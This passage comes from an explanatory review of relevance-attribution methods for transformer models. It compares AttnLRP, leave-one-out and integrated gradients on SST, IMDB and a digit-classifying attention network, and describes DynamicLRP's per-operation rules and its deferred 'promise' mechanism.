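Fixing the attention weights more than doubled the correlation on SST, which contains single sentences, but made almost no difference on the longer IMDB reviews. Blocking the softmax in only some layers improved the correlation most in the middle and later ones. The researchers suggest two sources of error in the softmax rule. It can assign relevance to weights that are only the softmax's default, and it relies on a derivative at one point, whereas removing a token is a large change.

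The two measures favor different methods on SST, and leave-one-out scores lower on the removal test than both versions of LRP. This can happen because leave-one-out removes one token at a time, while the removal test deletes several together. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either word alone may hardly affect the output, although removing both would. Leave-one-out then gives both words a low score, but a method that ranks them highly does well on the removal test. A method can therefore correlate poorly with leave-one-out and still be right about joint effects, or score well on the removal test without predicting the effect of any single token.

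AttnLRP's result for a product of three numbers depends on how they are grouped, and the same study tests whether this also happens in a network. In an attention layer without a softmax, multiplying queries by keys first or keys by values first gives the same output. The researchers built both versions with the same weights and applied them to small images of handwritten digits. The AttnLRP maps of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, and neither agreed with leave-one-out (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance doesn't ensure that an attribution matches the effect of removal.

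Standard attention is harder to regroup because the softmax comes between the two products. The study is also limited to BERT and this small network, and masking tokens can produce inputs unlike the training data.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

Each new architecture combines products, sums and normalizations differently, and existing software usually needs a separate adaptation for each one. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which assigns a rule to each basic operation instead of each type of layer. It applies these rules by following the computation graph, the record of operations that software keeps for differentiation. With rules for 47 types of operation, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including speech models and models that combine images and text.

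The graph stores only what the chain rule needs, which can be too little for a relevance rule. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both inputs, so the software doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but a rule that divides relevance in proportion to them needs their values. DynamicLRP handles this by postponing the division:

1. It creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues towards the input.
2. When it reaches an operation with a stored result, it recomputes the missing values from there.
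3. It then divides the relevance and passes it through the operations it had already visited.

LRP-0 wouldn't need this for a sum, because in terms of $g$ both inputs receive the incoming signal. Lee and Millan Arias give an example of a rule that instead divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For contributions of 4 and −3 and a relevance of 1, it gives 0.57 and 0.43, whereas LRP-0 gives 4 and −3. This avoids large shares that nearly cancel, but it assigns positive relevance to an input that lowers the sum.

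They report a score of 1.77 on the image classifier VGG in a removal test, compared with 1.69 for a specialized implementation, and equal performance on a vision transformer. On questions about a text, the most relevant token was correct in 93.70% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large. These tests are better evidence of the quality of the maps than the coverage figure is, since an operation can have a rule that isn't right for every network that uses it.
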